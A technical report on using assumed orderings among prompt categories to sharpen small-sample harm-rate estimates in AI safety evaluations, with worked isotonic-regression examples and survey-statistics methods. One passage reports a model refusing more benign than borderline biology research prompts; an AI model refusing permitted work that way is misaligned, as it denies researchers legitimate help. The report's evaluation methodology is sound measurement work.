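# Order-restricted estimates of harm rates across prompt categories in sampled AI evaluations

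## Harm rates by prompt category and the problem of small samples

Safety evaluations of AI systems commonly report a harm rate, the share of a model's responses that a grader (a person or another model) judges harmful. The responses come from a set of prompts that evaluators send the model or from a sample of its past conversations with users. Evaluators often report the rate separately for each category of prompt or user, such as violent crime, medical advice or users in a crisis, because one overall rate can hide a category in which the model does badly.

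Grading costs money, and splitting even a large sample by category may leave only a few dozen graded responses in each, too few to estimate a rate precisely. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they make estimates by age, region or occupation, and one of their remedies is to use prior knowledge of how the groups should be ordered. For example, average cholesterol rises with age, so if the estimate for 40-year-olds falls below the estimate for 30-year-olds, the reversal is probably noise. An estimator that forces the estimates into the right order can remove some of that noise.

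Assuming an order among prompt categories might also improve estimates of their harm rates. This report examines when that assumption makes the estimates more accurate and when it is unjustified. No published AI evaluation appears to impose such an order, so the report relies on surveys and other fields, related methods that AI researchers have tried, and worked calculations.

### The quantity to estimate

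Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treat the complete set of evaluation items as a finite population. This is the survey statistician's term for a definite list of units, each with a value that exists whether or not anyone looks at it. For harm rates the units are $N$ recorded responses or conversations. A grading rule gives unit $k$ the value $y_k = 1$ if it is harmful and $y_k = 0$ if it is not. The categories, which survey statisticians call domains, divide the population so that every unit belongs to exactly one. If category $d$ consists of the $N_d$ units in the set $U_d$, its true harm rate is

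$$\theta_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{k \in U_d} y_k .$$

The definition of a harm rate includes the grading rule. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, which complied fully 17% of the time and partially another 4%. The same responses therefore give a harm rate of 17% if only full compliance counts as harmful, or 21% if partial compliance counts too.

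The choice of population matters even more. Li and colleagues used a curated benchmark. They took prompts from two existing collections, sorted them into 14 categories, picked 10 for each category, and added 60 prompts from real users while keeping each category to at most 25. Harm rates from this benchmark describe its own prompts but give little information about how often ordinary users receive harmful help, because the researchers chose the prompts for coverage rather than in the proportions users send them.

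Sampled traffic can be used to estimate how often a problem appears in actual use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. That rate is for a week in which software development made up about 40% of the traffic.

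### Probability samples and direct estimates

Most evaluators can't grade a whole population, so they grade a sample. In a probability sample, every unit has a nonzero chance of selection that the evaluator knows, written $\pi_k$ for unit $k$. The chances need not be equal. For example, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Pinterest that gives widely viewed and risky-looking content a higher chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards.

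Deployed systems often fail this condition. A conversation may reach a human grader because a user complained or a filter flagged it, and then nobody knows how likely it was to be selected. Kawano and colleagues showed the effect of ignoring unequal selection on PRISM, a dataset in which users rated responses from language models. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then averaged the ratings as if the draw had been random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, so grading more responses made the wrong estimate look more certain. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

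With a probability sample, the evaluator can undo unequal selection by weighting. Let $s_d$ be the sampled units in category $d$. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

$$\hat\theta_d^{\,HT} = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{k \in s_d}\frac{y_k}{\pi_k} .$$

Each graded response stands in for $1/\pi_k$ responses in the population, and the estimate divides the weighted count of harmful ones by the true size of the category. The Hájek estimate replaces that true size with an estimate of it, the sum of the weights:

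$$\hat\theta_d^{\,H} = \frac{\sum_{k \in s_d} y_k/\pi_k}{\sum_{k \in s_d} 1/\pi_k} .$$

In plain words, it is the weighted share of graded responses that are harmful.

Suppose a category holds 1,000 conversations, of which a classifier flags 100. The evaluator selects each flagged conversation with probability 0.2 and each of the other 900 with probability 0.02, and draws 20 flagged and 15 unflagged ones. The grader finds four harmful conversations, all flagged. The raw share is 4 in 35, or 11%, which is high mostly because the evaluator sampled flagged conversations more heavily. Each flagged conversation in the sample has a weight of 5 and each unflagged one a weight of 50. The four harmful conversations therefore have a total weight of 20, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 20/1,000, or 2.0%. The Hájek estimate divides instead by the sum of all the sample weights, which is 850, and gives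 20/850, or 2.4%.

Oliva, Meyer and Opsomer (2017), in *Checking Validity of Monotone Domain Mean Estimators*, describe the Hájek estimate as "frequently preferred", since it doesn't require knowing $N_d$, the true size of the category. That suits AI traffic, where $N_d$ may be unknown because someone has to read a conversation before assigning it to a category. The estimate is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. If every unit in a category has the same chance of selection, the Hájek estimate is the share of the category's graded responses that are harmful.

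Both are direct estimates, meaning they use only graded responses from the category in question. They are also design-based, so they treat the population's values as fixed and all the randomness as coming from the selection of units. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is right on average over repeated draws, however the harmful responses came about. Shrinkage models pull each category's estimate towards a common pattern, and they gain precision by making assumptions about that pattern. An order restriction can stay within the design-based framework and add only the assumption that some categories' true rates are no higher than others'.

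### Small categories

Suppose an evaluator grades 25 randomly chosen responses in a category and finds 2 harmful. The direct estimate is 8%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for yes/no data, runs from about 2% to 25%. The data are compatible with either a 2% rate, which might pass as a minor flaw, or a 25% rate, which might stop a release.

A sample of about 25 labels per category is ordinary. In the benchmark study by Kawano and colleagues, a 10% sample of 9,324 questions gave 932 labels, or about 27 for each of 34 task types. The benchmark of Li and colleagues has as few as 10 prompts per category for any one model. One harmful response in 10 gives a Wilson interval for the harm rate from about 2% to 40%.

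The choice of interval matters for samples this small. For 2 harmful responses in 25, the textbook formula (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gives a range of −3% to 19%, which includes impossible negative rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares intervals in simulated evaluations of 15 to 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no scores. Bootstrap intervals, built by resampling the data, contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level in nearly all of the simulated conditions. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. A good interval describes the uncertainty in a small sample but does not reduce it.

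Grading more responses would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. With 32 harmful responses in 400, the estimate is again 8%, and the Wilson interval shrinks to roughly 6% to 11%. That requires grading sixteen times as many responses per category as a sample of 25. Across 14 categories, the total is 5,600 graded responses for a single version of a single model.

Small samples also make comparisons between categories unreliable. Suppose two categories have true harm rates of 5% and 10%, and an evaluator grades 25 random responses from each. By the binomial distribution, the category with the lower true rate shows more harmful responses about 17% of the time, and the two tie about 18% of the time. An evaluator who had good reason to know the true order beforehand could recognise such a reversal as noise.

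### Orders that an evaluator can assume

An order restriction is an assumption, made before anyone sees the data, that some categories' true rates are no higher than others'. In one example, *csurvey* (Liao and Meyer, 2025), a paper on software for such estimates, uses a US health survey to estimate the share of adults aged 21 to 40 with high cholesterol, a yes/no outcome like harm. The 1,680 participants fall into 160 categories by age, waist size and gender, with about 10 people in each, and the direct estimates jump up and down from one age to the next in ways that are biologically unlikely. Liao and Meyer assume that the share never falls as age or waist size increases. Where the direct estimates contradict this assumption, the estimator pools neighbouring categories, giving them one shared value.

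An AI example comes from the Claude.ai study. Sharma and colleagues rated how vulnerable each user seemed on a four-level scale, from a stable state to an acute crisis. The rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose steadily with vulnerability. Writing the four rates from least to most vulnerable, the order is

$$\theta_1 \le \theta_2 \le \theta_3 \le \theta_4 .$$

Only about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, so a random sample of 6,000 conversations would contain about 20 of them. An evaluator with a sample of that size might reasonably impose the order that Sharma and colleagues observed, although they did not impose it in their own estimates. They used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate both vulnerability and disempowerment potential, so part of the order could come from the grader.

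A simple order ranks all categories in one line, as here. *Estimation and inference of domain means subject to shape constraints* (Oliva, Meyer and Opsomer, 2018) extended the survey method to partial orders, which rank only some pairs of categories. Three partial orders come up often. A block order puts every category in one group below every category in another, with no ranking inside the groups. A grid order arranges categories by two variables, with an assumed order along each. A tree order puts one category below all the others, which are not ranked among themselves.

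The table compares the four for six categories, which form 15 pairs. Its survey examples come from Liao and Meyer and from Oliva and colleagues, and the AI counterparts are illustrations.

| Order | Survey example | Possible AI counterpart | Pairs ranked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple order | Cholesterol rises with age | Harm rate rises with user vulnerability | 15 |
| Grid, two rows by three columns | Glucose rises with age and falls with weekly exercise | Harm rate rises with vulnerability and with attachment to the assistant | 12 |
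| Block order, three below three | Salaries are lower in rural areas than in major cities | Harm rate is lower in technical conversations than in personal ones | 9 |
| Tree order | A placebo has a smaller effect than any treatment | Harmless control prompts have a lower harm rate than any risky category | 5 |

The last column roughly measures how much the evaluator claims to know. A simple order over six kinds of harm requires a view on whether fraud prompts elicit more harmful responses than hate-speech prompts. Few people could defend such a view, and a tree order doesn't require one. Support for the AI examples is uneven. Sharma and colleagues found far lower rates in software conversations (under 1%) than in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%), which fits the block order. But they looked at vulnerability and attachment separately, so the grid is a guess about how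 the two combine.

### Worse harms and more frequent harms

Many evaluators will also have severity tiers, which rank prompts by how serious the requested or possible harm is rather than by how vulnerable the user is. Severity tiers alone don't justify an order restriction on harm rates, because the restriction requires a claim about how often harm occurs in one category compared with another.

A more serious category of prompts can have a lower harm rate. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the models declined 95% of violent-crime prompts but only 47% of prompts for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. If any compliance counts as harm, the harm rates are about 5% and 53%. A plausible reason for the difference is that developers train their models hardest against the worst requests.

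That reasoning suggests the opposite assumption, that harm rates fall as severity rises, but the same data give it little support. The models declined intellectual-property prompts more often than prompts about child sexual exploitation or indiscriminate weapons, and few people would consider copyright infringement the most serious of the three. The wording of the prompts may explain some of this, since a few vague prompts can change the rate in a category of only 10 to 25.

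Even a risk scale built for a single subject can fail to predict the order of the rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests how often models refuse biological research prompts, which it groups into risk tiers. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, although one would expect refusals to increase with risk. Refusal is a different outcome from harm, but imposing the expected order on this model's refusal rates would have hidden a real oddity in its behaviour.

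Confusing severity with frequency can produce large errors. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the harm rate for violent crime is at least as high as the rate for specialised advice, because violent crime is worse than bad advice. Direct estimates of 5% for violent crime and 53% for specialised advice violate this assumption, so the estimator pools them and, with equal weights, assigns 29% to both. If the direct estimates were about right, 29% is almost six times the true rate for violent crime and little more than half the true rate for specialised advice.

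## How an order-restricted estimate is computed

The 29% in the last example comes from a least-squares calculation, which finds the set of rates closest to the direct estimates among all sets that respect the assumed order. This calculation is called isotonic regression, and statisticians have used it since the 1950s. Wu, Meyer and Opsomer introduced it to survey estimation in 2016, for simple orders. *Penalized Isotonic Regression and an Application in Survey Sampling* (Wu, 2016) gives the derivation.

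### The least-squares problem

Number the categories from 1 to $D$, starting with the lowest assumed harm rate. The order-restricted estimates are the values of $t_1, \dots, t_D$ that solve

$$\min_{t_1,\dots,t_D}\ \sum_{d=1}^{D}\hat N_d\,(\hat\theta_d - t_d)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_1\le t_2\le\dots\le t_D .$$

Here $\hat\theta_d$ is the Hájek form of the direct estimate for category $d$, and $t_d$ is a candidate to replace it. Each squared difference measures how far the candidate is from the category's own data. The weight $\hat N_d$ is the category's estimated size, which is also the denominator of the Hájek estimate. The inequalities on the right are the order restriction. The solution is denoted $\tilde\theta_d$.

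The weights determine which categories' estimates change most. If every response has the same chance of selection, $\hat N_d$ is proportional to the number of graded responses, so the estimate for a category with 200 graded responses changes less than the estimate for one with 10. If the chances are unequal, $\hat N_d$ instead reflects the category's size in the population. A common category with few graded responses can then change its neighbours' estimates a lot, which affects accuracy.

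When the direct estimates already respect the order, they solve the problem themselves and the estimator changes nothing.

### Pooling neighbours that are out of order

For a simple order, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the exact solution:

1. Treat each category as a pool of its own, with its direct estimate and its weight.
2. Look for two neighbouring pools in which the lower-ranked pool has the higher rate.
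3. Merge them. The new pool's rate is the weighted average of the two rates, and its weight is the sum of the two weights.
4. Compare the new pool with its neighbours on both sides, and merge again if either pair is out of order.
5. Stop when the rates never fall from one pool to the next. Every category receives the rate of its pool.

Suppose an evaluator sorts conversations into five tiers of user vulnerability and assumes the harm rate never falls as vulnerability rises. Every conversation has the same chance of selection, so each tier's sample size can serve as its weight.

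| Tier | Harmful / graded | Direct estimate | Order-restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 200 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 5 / 100 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1 / 40 | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 3 / 25 | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 1 / 10 | 10.0% | 11.4% |

Tiers 1 and 2 are in order. Tier 3 has a lower rate than tier 2, so the algorithm merges them into a pool with 6 harmful responses in 140, or 4.3%. This is still above tier 1's rate, so tier 1 stays separate. Tier 5 has a lower rate than tier 4, so the algorithm merges them too, which gives 4 in 35, or 11.4%. The rates are now 2.0% for tier 1, 4.3% for tiers 2 and 3, and 11.4% for tiers 4 and 5. The algorithm stops because they are in order.

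Tier 1 kept its direct estimate because it was never out of order with a neighbouring tier's. In each merged pair, the estimate for the tier with fewer graded responses changed more. For example, tier 3's estimate rose by 1.8 percentage points, while tier 2's fell by 0.7.

The evaluator could also have restored the order by raising tier 3 to 5% or lowering tier 2 to 2.5%, but either change would depart further from the data than moving both tiers to 4.3%. Raising tier 3 adds 40 × 2.5², or 250, to the least-squares sum (in squared percentage points times sample size). Lowering tier 2 adds 100 × 2.5², or 625, and moving both adds about 179.

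The backward check in step 4 matters when a merged pool's rate drops below the rate of the category before it. Suppose the grader had found only 2 harmful responses in tier 2 and none in tier 3. Their pooled rate would be 2 in 140, or 1.4%, which is below tier 1's 2%. The algorithm would then merge all three tiers, giving 6 in 340, or 1.8%.

Pooling only reallocates the estimated harm among neighbouring categories, so it never changes the overall rate. The grader found 14 harmful responses in 375, and multiplying each order-restricted estimate by its tier's sample size and adding the results also gives 14.

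### A formula for each category

The same solution has an explicit formula, which Wu credits to a 1955 paper by the statistician H. D. Brunk:

$$\tilde\theta_d=\max_{i\le d}\ \min_{j\ge d}\ \operatorname{Av}(i,j).$$

$\operatorname{Av}(i,j)$ is the weighted share of harmful responses in categories $i$ to $j$ taken together. The estimate for category $d$ depends on the averages for all runs of consecutive categories that include $d$. Each starting category has a smallest average among the runs that begin there, and the estimate is the largest of these minimums.

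For tier 3 in the example, the averages are:

| Run begins at | Ends at tier 3 | Ends at tier 4 | Ends at tier 5 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Tier 2 | 4.3% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Tier 3 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 2.5% |

The largest value in the last column is 4.3%, as before.

Under this formula, an order restriction can lower the estimate for the lowest category but never raise it. Every run that includes the lowest category must begin there, so its estimate is the smallest average in a list that contains its own direct estimate. By the same reasoning, the restriction can raise the estimate for the highest category but never lower it. Tier 5 went up from 10% to 11.4%, and no results in tiers 1 to 4 could have brought it below 10%.

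Wu also describes a graphical version, which plots the running total of graded responses (0, 200, 300, 340, 365, 375) on the horizontal axis and the running total of harmful ones (0, 4, 9, 10, 13, 14) on the vertical axis. A string is then pulled tight from the first point to the last, with no point below it. Between its ends, the string touches only the points at 200 and 340, where it bends. Its three straight pieces have slopes of 2.0%, 4.3% and 11.4%, and each bend marks a boundary between pools.

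Each estimate is an ordinary weighted share for a merged category, so it is easy to explain to users of the figures. Wu points out that a survey agency can also reuse the merged categories for other variables, so that all its tables use the same groups. An evaluator could likewise report refusal rates for the categories merged using the harm rates, though the refusal rates need not follow any order.

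### Partial orders and constraint matrices

Pool-adjacent-violators needs the categories to be ordered in a single line, which a partial order does not provide. In *Estimation and inference of domain means subject to qualitative constraints*, Oliva-Aviles, Meyer and Opsomer (2020) solved the general problem by writing the assumptions as a matrix.

In a constraint matrix $A$, each row states one inequality and each column belongs to one category. A row has −1 in the column of the category with the lower assumed rate, 1 in the column of the category with the higher one, and 0 elsewhere. Xu and Meyer (2023), in *One-sided testing of population domain means in surveys*, give the matrix for a block order over four categories, in which categories 1 and 2 both rank below categories 3 and 4:

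| Row of $A$ | Assumption | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $\theta_1\le\theta_3$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | $\theta_1\le\theta_4$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | $\theta_2\le\theta_3$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | $\theta_2\le\theta_4$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the first row by a list of rates gives $\theta_3-\theta_1$, which is at least zero if category 1's rate is no higher than category 3's. The four assumptions together are $A\theta\ge 0$. No row compares category 1 with category 2, or category 3 with category 4.

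The estimation problem keeps its earlier form, with the matrix in place of the chain of inequalities:

$$\min_{t}\ (\hat\theta-t)^{\top}W(\hat\theta-t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad At\ge 0 .$$

Here $\hat\theta$ and $t$ are columns of the direct estimates and the candidates, respectively. $W$ is a matrix with the categories' estimated population shares, $\hat N_d/\hat N$, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where $\hat N$ is the sum of the $\hat N_d$. Dividing by $\hat N$ scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't change the solution.

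Suppose categories 1 to 4 are conversations about coding, data analysis, relationships and health, in that order. The evaluator grades 50 randomly chosen responses in each, the categories are equally common, and the direct estimates are 2%, 8%, 6% and 12%. Multiplying $A$ by these estimates gives 4, 10, −2 and 4. The third row gives a negative number because the estimate for data analysis (8%) is above the estimate for relationships (6%). The solution pools those two at 7% and leaves coding at 2% and health at 12%.

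The number of rows depends on the type of order. A simple order over $D$ categories needs $D-1$ rows. A block order needs one row for every pair of categories in successive blocks, so 14 categories in blocks of five, five and four need 5 × 5 + 5 × 4 = 45 rows. Comparisons between the first and third blocks need no rows because they follow from the others. Oliva and colleagues require a matrix without redundant rows, which they call irreducible.

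A max-min formula also exists for partial orders, using lower sets and upper sets instead of unbroken runs. A lower set is a group of categories that includes every category ranked below any of its members, and an upper set includes every category ranked above any of its members. The formula averages over the overlaps between lower sets and upper sets. It is rarely practical to evaluate because the number of sets grows quickly. By Wu's count, a grid of 10 rows and 10 columns has 184,756 lower sets.

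### Projection onto a cone

A faster method uses geometry. Suppose there are two categories, and the first has a rate no higher than the second's. If every possible pair of rates is plotted as a point, with the first category's rate on the horizontal axis, the pairs that respect this order lie on or above the diagonal line where the two rates are equal.

```
rate in category 2
7% |              /
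6% |  order     /
5% |  holds   /
4% |        P
3% |      /   .
2% |    /       D
1% |  /
0% +----------------
    0   2   4   6  %   rate in category 1
```

Suppose two equally weighted categories have direct estimates of 6% and 2%, plotted at point D. D is below the diagonal, so the estimator moves it to P, the nearest point where the order holds. Both rates at P are 4%, the average of 6% and 2%. If D were above the diagonal, it would stay where it is. With unequal weights, the method first stretches each axis by the square root of its category's weight, and the shared rate at P is then closer to the heavier category's direct estimate.

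The region above the diagonal is a cone, meaning that multiplying any point in it by a positive number gives another point in it. For example, if 2% and 5% respect the order, so do 4% and 10%. Moving a point to the nearest point of a region is called projection. Each additional category adds a dimension, and each row of $A$ excludes the points that violate one inequality. The remaining region is a cone with several flat faces, and projecting onto a face pools the categories on the two sides of the corresponding inequality.

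The hard part is finding the right face. Xu and Meyer call a constraint binding when the two categories it compares receive equal estimates. A computer could try every set of binding constraints, but 45 constraints have about 35 trillion subsets. The statistician Mary Meyer developed the cone projection algorithm, which avoids that search by working with the correction, the difference between the order-restricted estimates and the direct ones.

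With equal weights, the correction is always a sum of rows of $A$, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. In the four-category example, the correction is one percentage point times the third row, so it subtracts one point from data analysis and adds one to relationships. The same holds for unequal weights after rescaling. The rows are known in advance, so the algorithm can build the correction from them.

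### Confidence intervals

Pooled estimates are more precise because they average over more responses. The simplest way to measure the gain is to treat the pools as if the evaluator had chosen them before seeing any data. The usual survey formula then gives the variance of a pool's estimate. For a pool $P$ with graded responses $s_P$, total weight $\hat N_P$ and estimate $\tilde\theta_P$, it is

$$\hat V(\tilde\theta_P)=\frac{1}{\hat N_P^{2}}\sum_{k\in s_P}\sum_{l\in s_P}\frac{\pi_{kl}-\pi_k\pi_l}{\pi_{kl}}\cdot\frac{y_k-\tilde\theta_P}{\pi_k}\cdot\frac{y_l-\tilde\theta_P}{\pi_l}.$$

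Here $\pi_{kl}$ is the probability that the sample includes both responses $k$ and $l$. It matters when selections are linked, for instance when an evaluator samples users and then grades several conversations from each. For a simple random sample from a large population, the formula reduces to roughly $\tilde\theta_P(1-\tilde\theta_P)/n_P$, where $n_P$ is the number of graded responses in the pool.

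In the five-tier example, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points for tier 5 alone and 5.4 for tiers 4 and 5 pooled. For tier 3, it falls from 2.5 to 1.7.

Those figures understate the uncertainty, because the data determined which tiers were pooled. One more harmful response among the ten in tier 5 would have raised its direct estimate to 20%, above tier 4's 12%. The algorithm would then have left the two tiers separate, and tier 5's standard error would have been 12.6 points instead of 5.4. Wu proved that, as the sample grows, the chance that its pools differ from those the whole population would produce shrinks to zero. The simple formula therefore works in large samples, but a tier with ten graded responses is far too small to rely on that result.

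*Improved variance estimation for inequality-constrained domain mean estimators using survey data* (Xu, Meyer and Opsomer, 2021) deals with this by averaging over the poolings that could have occurred. Each possible pooling implies its own covariance matrix, which contains the variance of every category's estimate and the covariance of every pair. The mixture covariance is the average of these matrices, weighted by the estimated probability of each pooling.

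To estimate the probability of each pooling, the computer uses the estimated covariance of the direct estimates to generate many random sets of estimates, projects each set onto the cone and records which constraints bind. The estimated probability is the share of sets that produce that pooling. Xu and Meyer describe this kind of simulation for a related hypothesis test and suggest about 1,000 repetitions.

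Suppose the simulation pools tiers 4 and 5 in 60% of the repetitions and separates them in the other 40%, and ignore all other poolings. The mixture variance for tier 5 is then

$$0.6\times 5.4^2+0.4\times 9.5^2\approx 53,$$

and the standard error is its square root, 7.3 points. That lies between the 5.4 points that treat the pool as certain and the 9.5 points that ignore the order. Xu, in *Some topics on survey estimators under shape constraints*, proves that the mixture estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true variance as the sample grows, and reports better coverage in simulations.

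The evaluator can also estimate the variance by resampling. Oliva and colleagues tried a jackknife, which divides the sample into $G$ random groups, leaves out one group at a time and multiplies the remaining weights by $G/(G-1)$. The evaluator recomputes the order-restricted estimates each time, and their spread gives the variance. Because the pools can change between recomputations, the spread includes some of the uncertainty about the pooling. Many large surveys already publish weights for such calculations.

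### Yes/no outcomes

Pooling needs no adjustment for harm rates, because an average of shares always lies between 0% and 100%. If the categories follow a simple order and the responses are independent and equally weighted, the pooled shares are also the maximum-likelihood estimates, which are the ordered rates that make the observed counts most probable.

Intervals need an adjustment because the textbook formula can include negative rates, as it can for direct estimates. For tier 5 it gives −3% to 26%. The usual remedy is to compute the interval for the log-odds, $\log\{\theta/(1-\theta)\}$, which can take any value, and then convert its ends back to rates. Log-odds rise whenever the rate rises, so the rates and their log-odds have the same order. Liao and Meyer handle their yes/no cholesterol outcome this way. With the mixture standard errors, the interval becomes roughly 3.0% to 35% for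 tier 5 and 4.0% to 29% for tier 4.

These intervals contain a small contradiction, because tier 5's rate is assumed to be at least as high as tier 4's, but its lower limit is 3.0% and tier 4's is 4.0%. *Design-based estimation of small and empty domains in survey data analysis* (Liao, Meyer and Xu, 2024) removes such contradictions by projecting the limits onto the cone as well, with sample sizes as weights. The lower limits of tiers 4 and 5 both become (25 × 4.0 + 10 × 3.0)/35, or 3.7%. The upper limits are already in order, so they do not change. Tier 5's lower limit moves further than tier 4's because tier 5 has fewer graded responses.

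Log-odds don't help when a pool contains no harmful responses. The estimated rate is zero, its log-odds are minus infinity, and the variance formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model never causes harm in those categories. Such a pool needs an interval designed for zero counts.

### Categories with no graded responses

A direct estimate needs at least one graded response, but an order restriction can provide an estimate for a category that has none. Liao and colleagues illustrate the method with 20 categories in a simple order, of which only the 16th is empty. Its true value must lie between those of the 15th and the 17th, so its interval runs from the lower limit for category 15 to the upper limit for category 17. The point estimate is the midpoint of that interval or, if that would violate the order, the nearest value that does not.

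In a partial order, an empty category may have several categories ranked below it and several above. The method sets the empty category's lower limit to the highest lower limit among the categories below it, and its upper limit to the lowest upper limit among those above it.

Suppose the grader had seen no responses from tier 3 in the earlier example. Tier 2, with 5 harmful responses in 100, has a Wilson interval of 2% to 11%. Tiers 4 and 5 pooled, with 4 in 35, have an interval of 5% to 26%. If we use these intervals for simplicity, tier 3's interval runs from the lower end of the first to the upper end of the second, which is 2% to 26%, with a midpoint of 14%. That is higher than the 11.4% estimate for tier 4, so the estimate for tier 3 is lowered to 11.4%.

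The interval is informative, but the point estimate is unreliable. In the original example, tier 3 had 40 graded responses, a direct estimate of 2.5% and an order-restricted estimate of 4.3%. Without those responses, the order-restricted estimate nearly triples because the interval for the tiers above is wide. An evaluator using this method should report the interval and mark the category as having no data.

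The method is weakest at the ends of the order. If the top tier is empty, the order sets a lower limit on its harm rate, but there is no tier above it to set an upper limit below 100%. Liao and colleagues give no point estimate in such cases. An evaluator can easily run into this problem, because the most vulnerable users are both the rarest in a random sample and the top tier of the assumed order. Only graded responses from that tier, perhaps from deliberate oversampling, can bring the upper limit below 100%.

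### The csurvey package

The R package csurvey carries out all of these calculations. The evaluator first describes the sample with the older survey package, giving the sampling weights and any strata or clusters. If that description is stored as `ds`, one line fits a simple order to a yes/no harm variable:

`csvy(harmful ~ incr(tier), design = ds, family = binomial(link = "logit"))`

The term `incr(tier)` keeps the estimated rate from falling as the tier number rises, and `decr(tier)` keeps it from rising. For a grid order, the formula `harmful ~ incr(vulnerability) * incr(attachment)` keeps the rate from falling as either variable increases. Replacing `incr(attachment)` with `attachment` keeps a separate estimate for each level of attachment without ranking the levels. For the block order over four categories, the term is `block.Ord(category, order = c(1, 1, 2, 2))`, where the numbers assign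 each category to a block.

The package builds the constraint matrix from the formula, computes the mixture covariance and prints the cone information criterion, a score for comparing the order-restricted estimates with the unrestricted ones. By default it simulates only 100 sets of estimates for the mixture, and the argument `n.mix` changes that number. If some categories are empty, `nD` must give the total number of categories, because the total can't be determined from the data alone. *Constrained Regression for Survey Data* (Liao, 2025) lists version 1.15, dated December 2025, which uses a separate package, coneproj, for the projections.

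## What theory says about accuracy

When the data contradict the assumed order, the order-restricted estimate differs from the direct one, and an evaluator can't tell from a single sample which is closer to the true value. Theory can establish which is closer on average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn. The usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value and equals the variance plus the squared bias. Pooling usually lowers the variance but adds bias, so it can make an estimate more or less accurate.

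The derivations and numerical examples in this section are worked calculations, except where a source is named.

### Two categories with equal samples

Suppose two categories have true harm rates $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the evaluator assumes that $\theta_1\le\theta_2$. The direct estimates $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$ have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error $\sigma$, and the two categories have equal weight. Write $m$ for the average of the two direct estimates and $g=\hat\theta_2-\hat\theta_1$ for the gap between them. Then

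$$\hat\theta_1=m-\tfrac12 g,\qquad \hat\theta_2=m+\tfrac12 g .$$

The order restriction leaves $m$ alone and replaces a negative gap with zero. With $g^+=\max(g,0)$, the order-restricted estimates are

$$\tilde\theta_1=m-\tfrac12 g^+,\qquad \tilde\theta_2=m+\tfrac12 g^+ .$$

Because the two errors have equal variance, $m$ and $g$ are independent. The variance of $m$ is $\sigma^2/2$, and the variance of $g$ is $2\sigma^2$. If the true gap is $\gamma=\theta_2-\theta_1$, each order-restricted estimate therefore has mean squared error

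$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac14\,E\big[(g^+-\gamma)^2\big].$$

For the direct estimates, $g$ takes the place of $g^+$, and the formula gives $\sigma^2/2+\sigma^2/2=\sigma^2$.

If the true rates are equal, $\gamma$ is zero and $g$ is negative in half of all samples. Setting those negative gaps to zero halves the average squared gap, so the second term falls from $\sigma^2/2$ to $\sigma^2/4$. The mean squared error of each estimate falls to $0.75\sigma^2$.

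The order restriction also biases the estimates. $g^+$ is never negative, so its average is above zero even though the true gap is zero. On average, the lower-ranked category's estimate is too low by $\sigma/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, about $0.28\sigma$, and the higher-ranked category's estimate is too high by the same amount. At a true rate of 10% with 25 graded responses per category, $\sigma$ is 6 percentage points and the bias is about 1.7 points.

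### How wrong the order can be

The same formula covers true rates that differ in either direction. Let $h$ be the true gap divided by $\sigma\sqrt2$, the standard error of the difference between the two direct estimates. The mean squared error as a fraction of the direct estimate's is

$$1-\tfrac12\big[(1-h^2)\,\Phi(-h)+h\,\varphi(h)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. A negative $h$ means that the true order is the reverse of the assumed one. The table converts $h$ into percentage points for harm rates near 10%.

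| True gap, in standard errors of the difference | Gap with 25 responses each | Gap with 400 responses each | Mean squared error, relative to direct | Bias of each estimate, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 points | 2.1 points | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| −0.5 | −4.2 | −1.1 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| −0.84 | −7.1 | −1.8 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| −1 | −8.5 | −2.1 | 1.12 | 0.77 |

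The restriction helps most when the true rates are equal, and it still helps when the true order is reversed by a small gap. It stops helping when that gap reaches about 0.84 standard errors of the difference, which is about 7 percentage points with 25 responses per category and 1.8 points with 400.

Always pooling the two categories, whatever the data, is as accurate as the direct estimate when the true gap between them is exactly one standard error in either direction. If the assumed order is wrong, the order-restricted estimate matches the direct estimate at a slightly smaller gap. If the assumed order is right, it is never less accurate.

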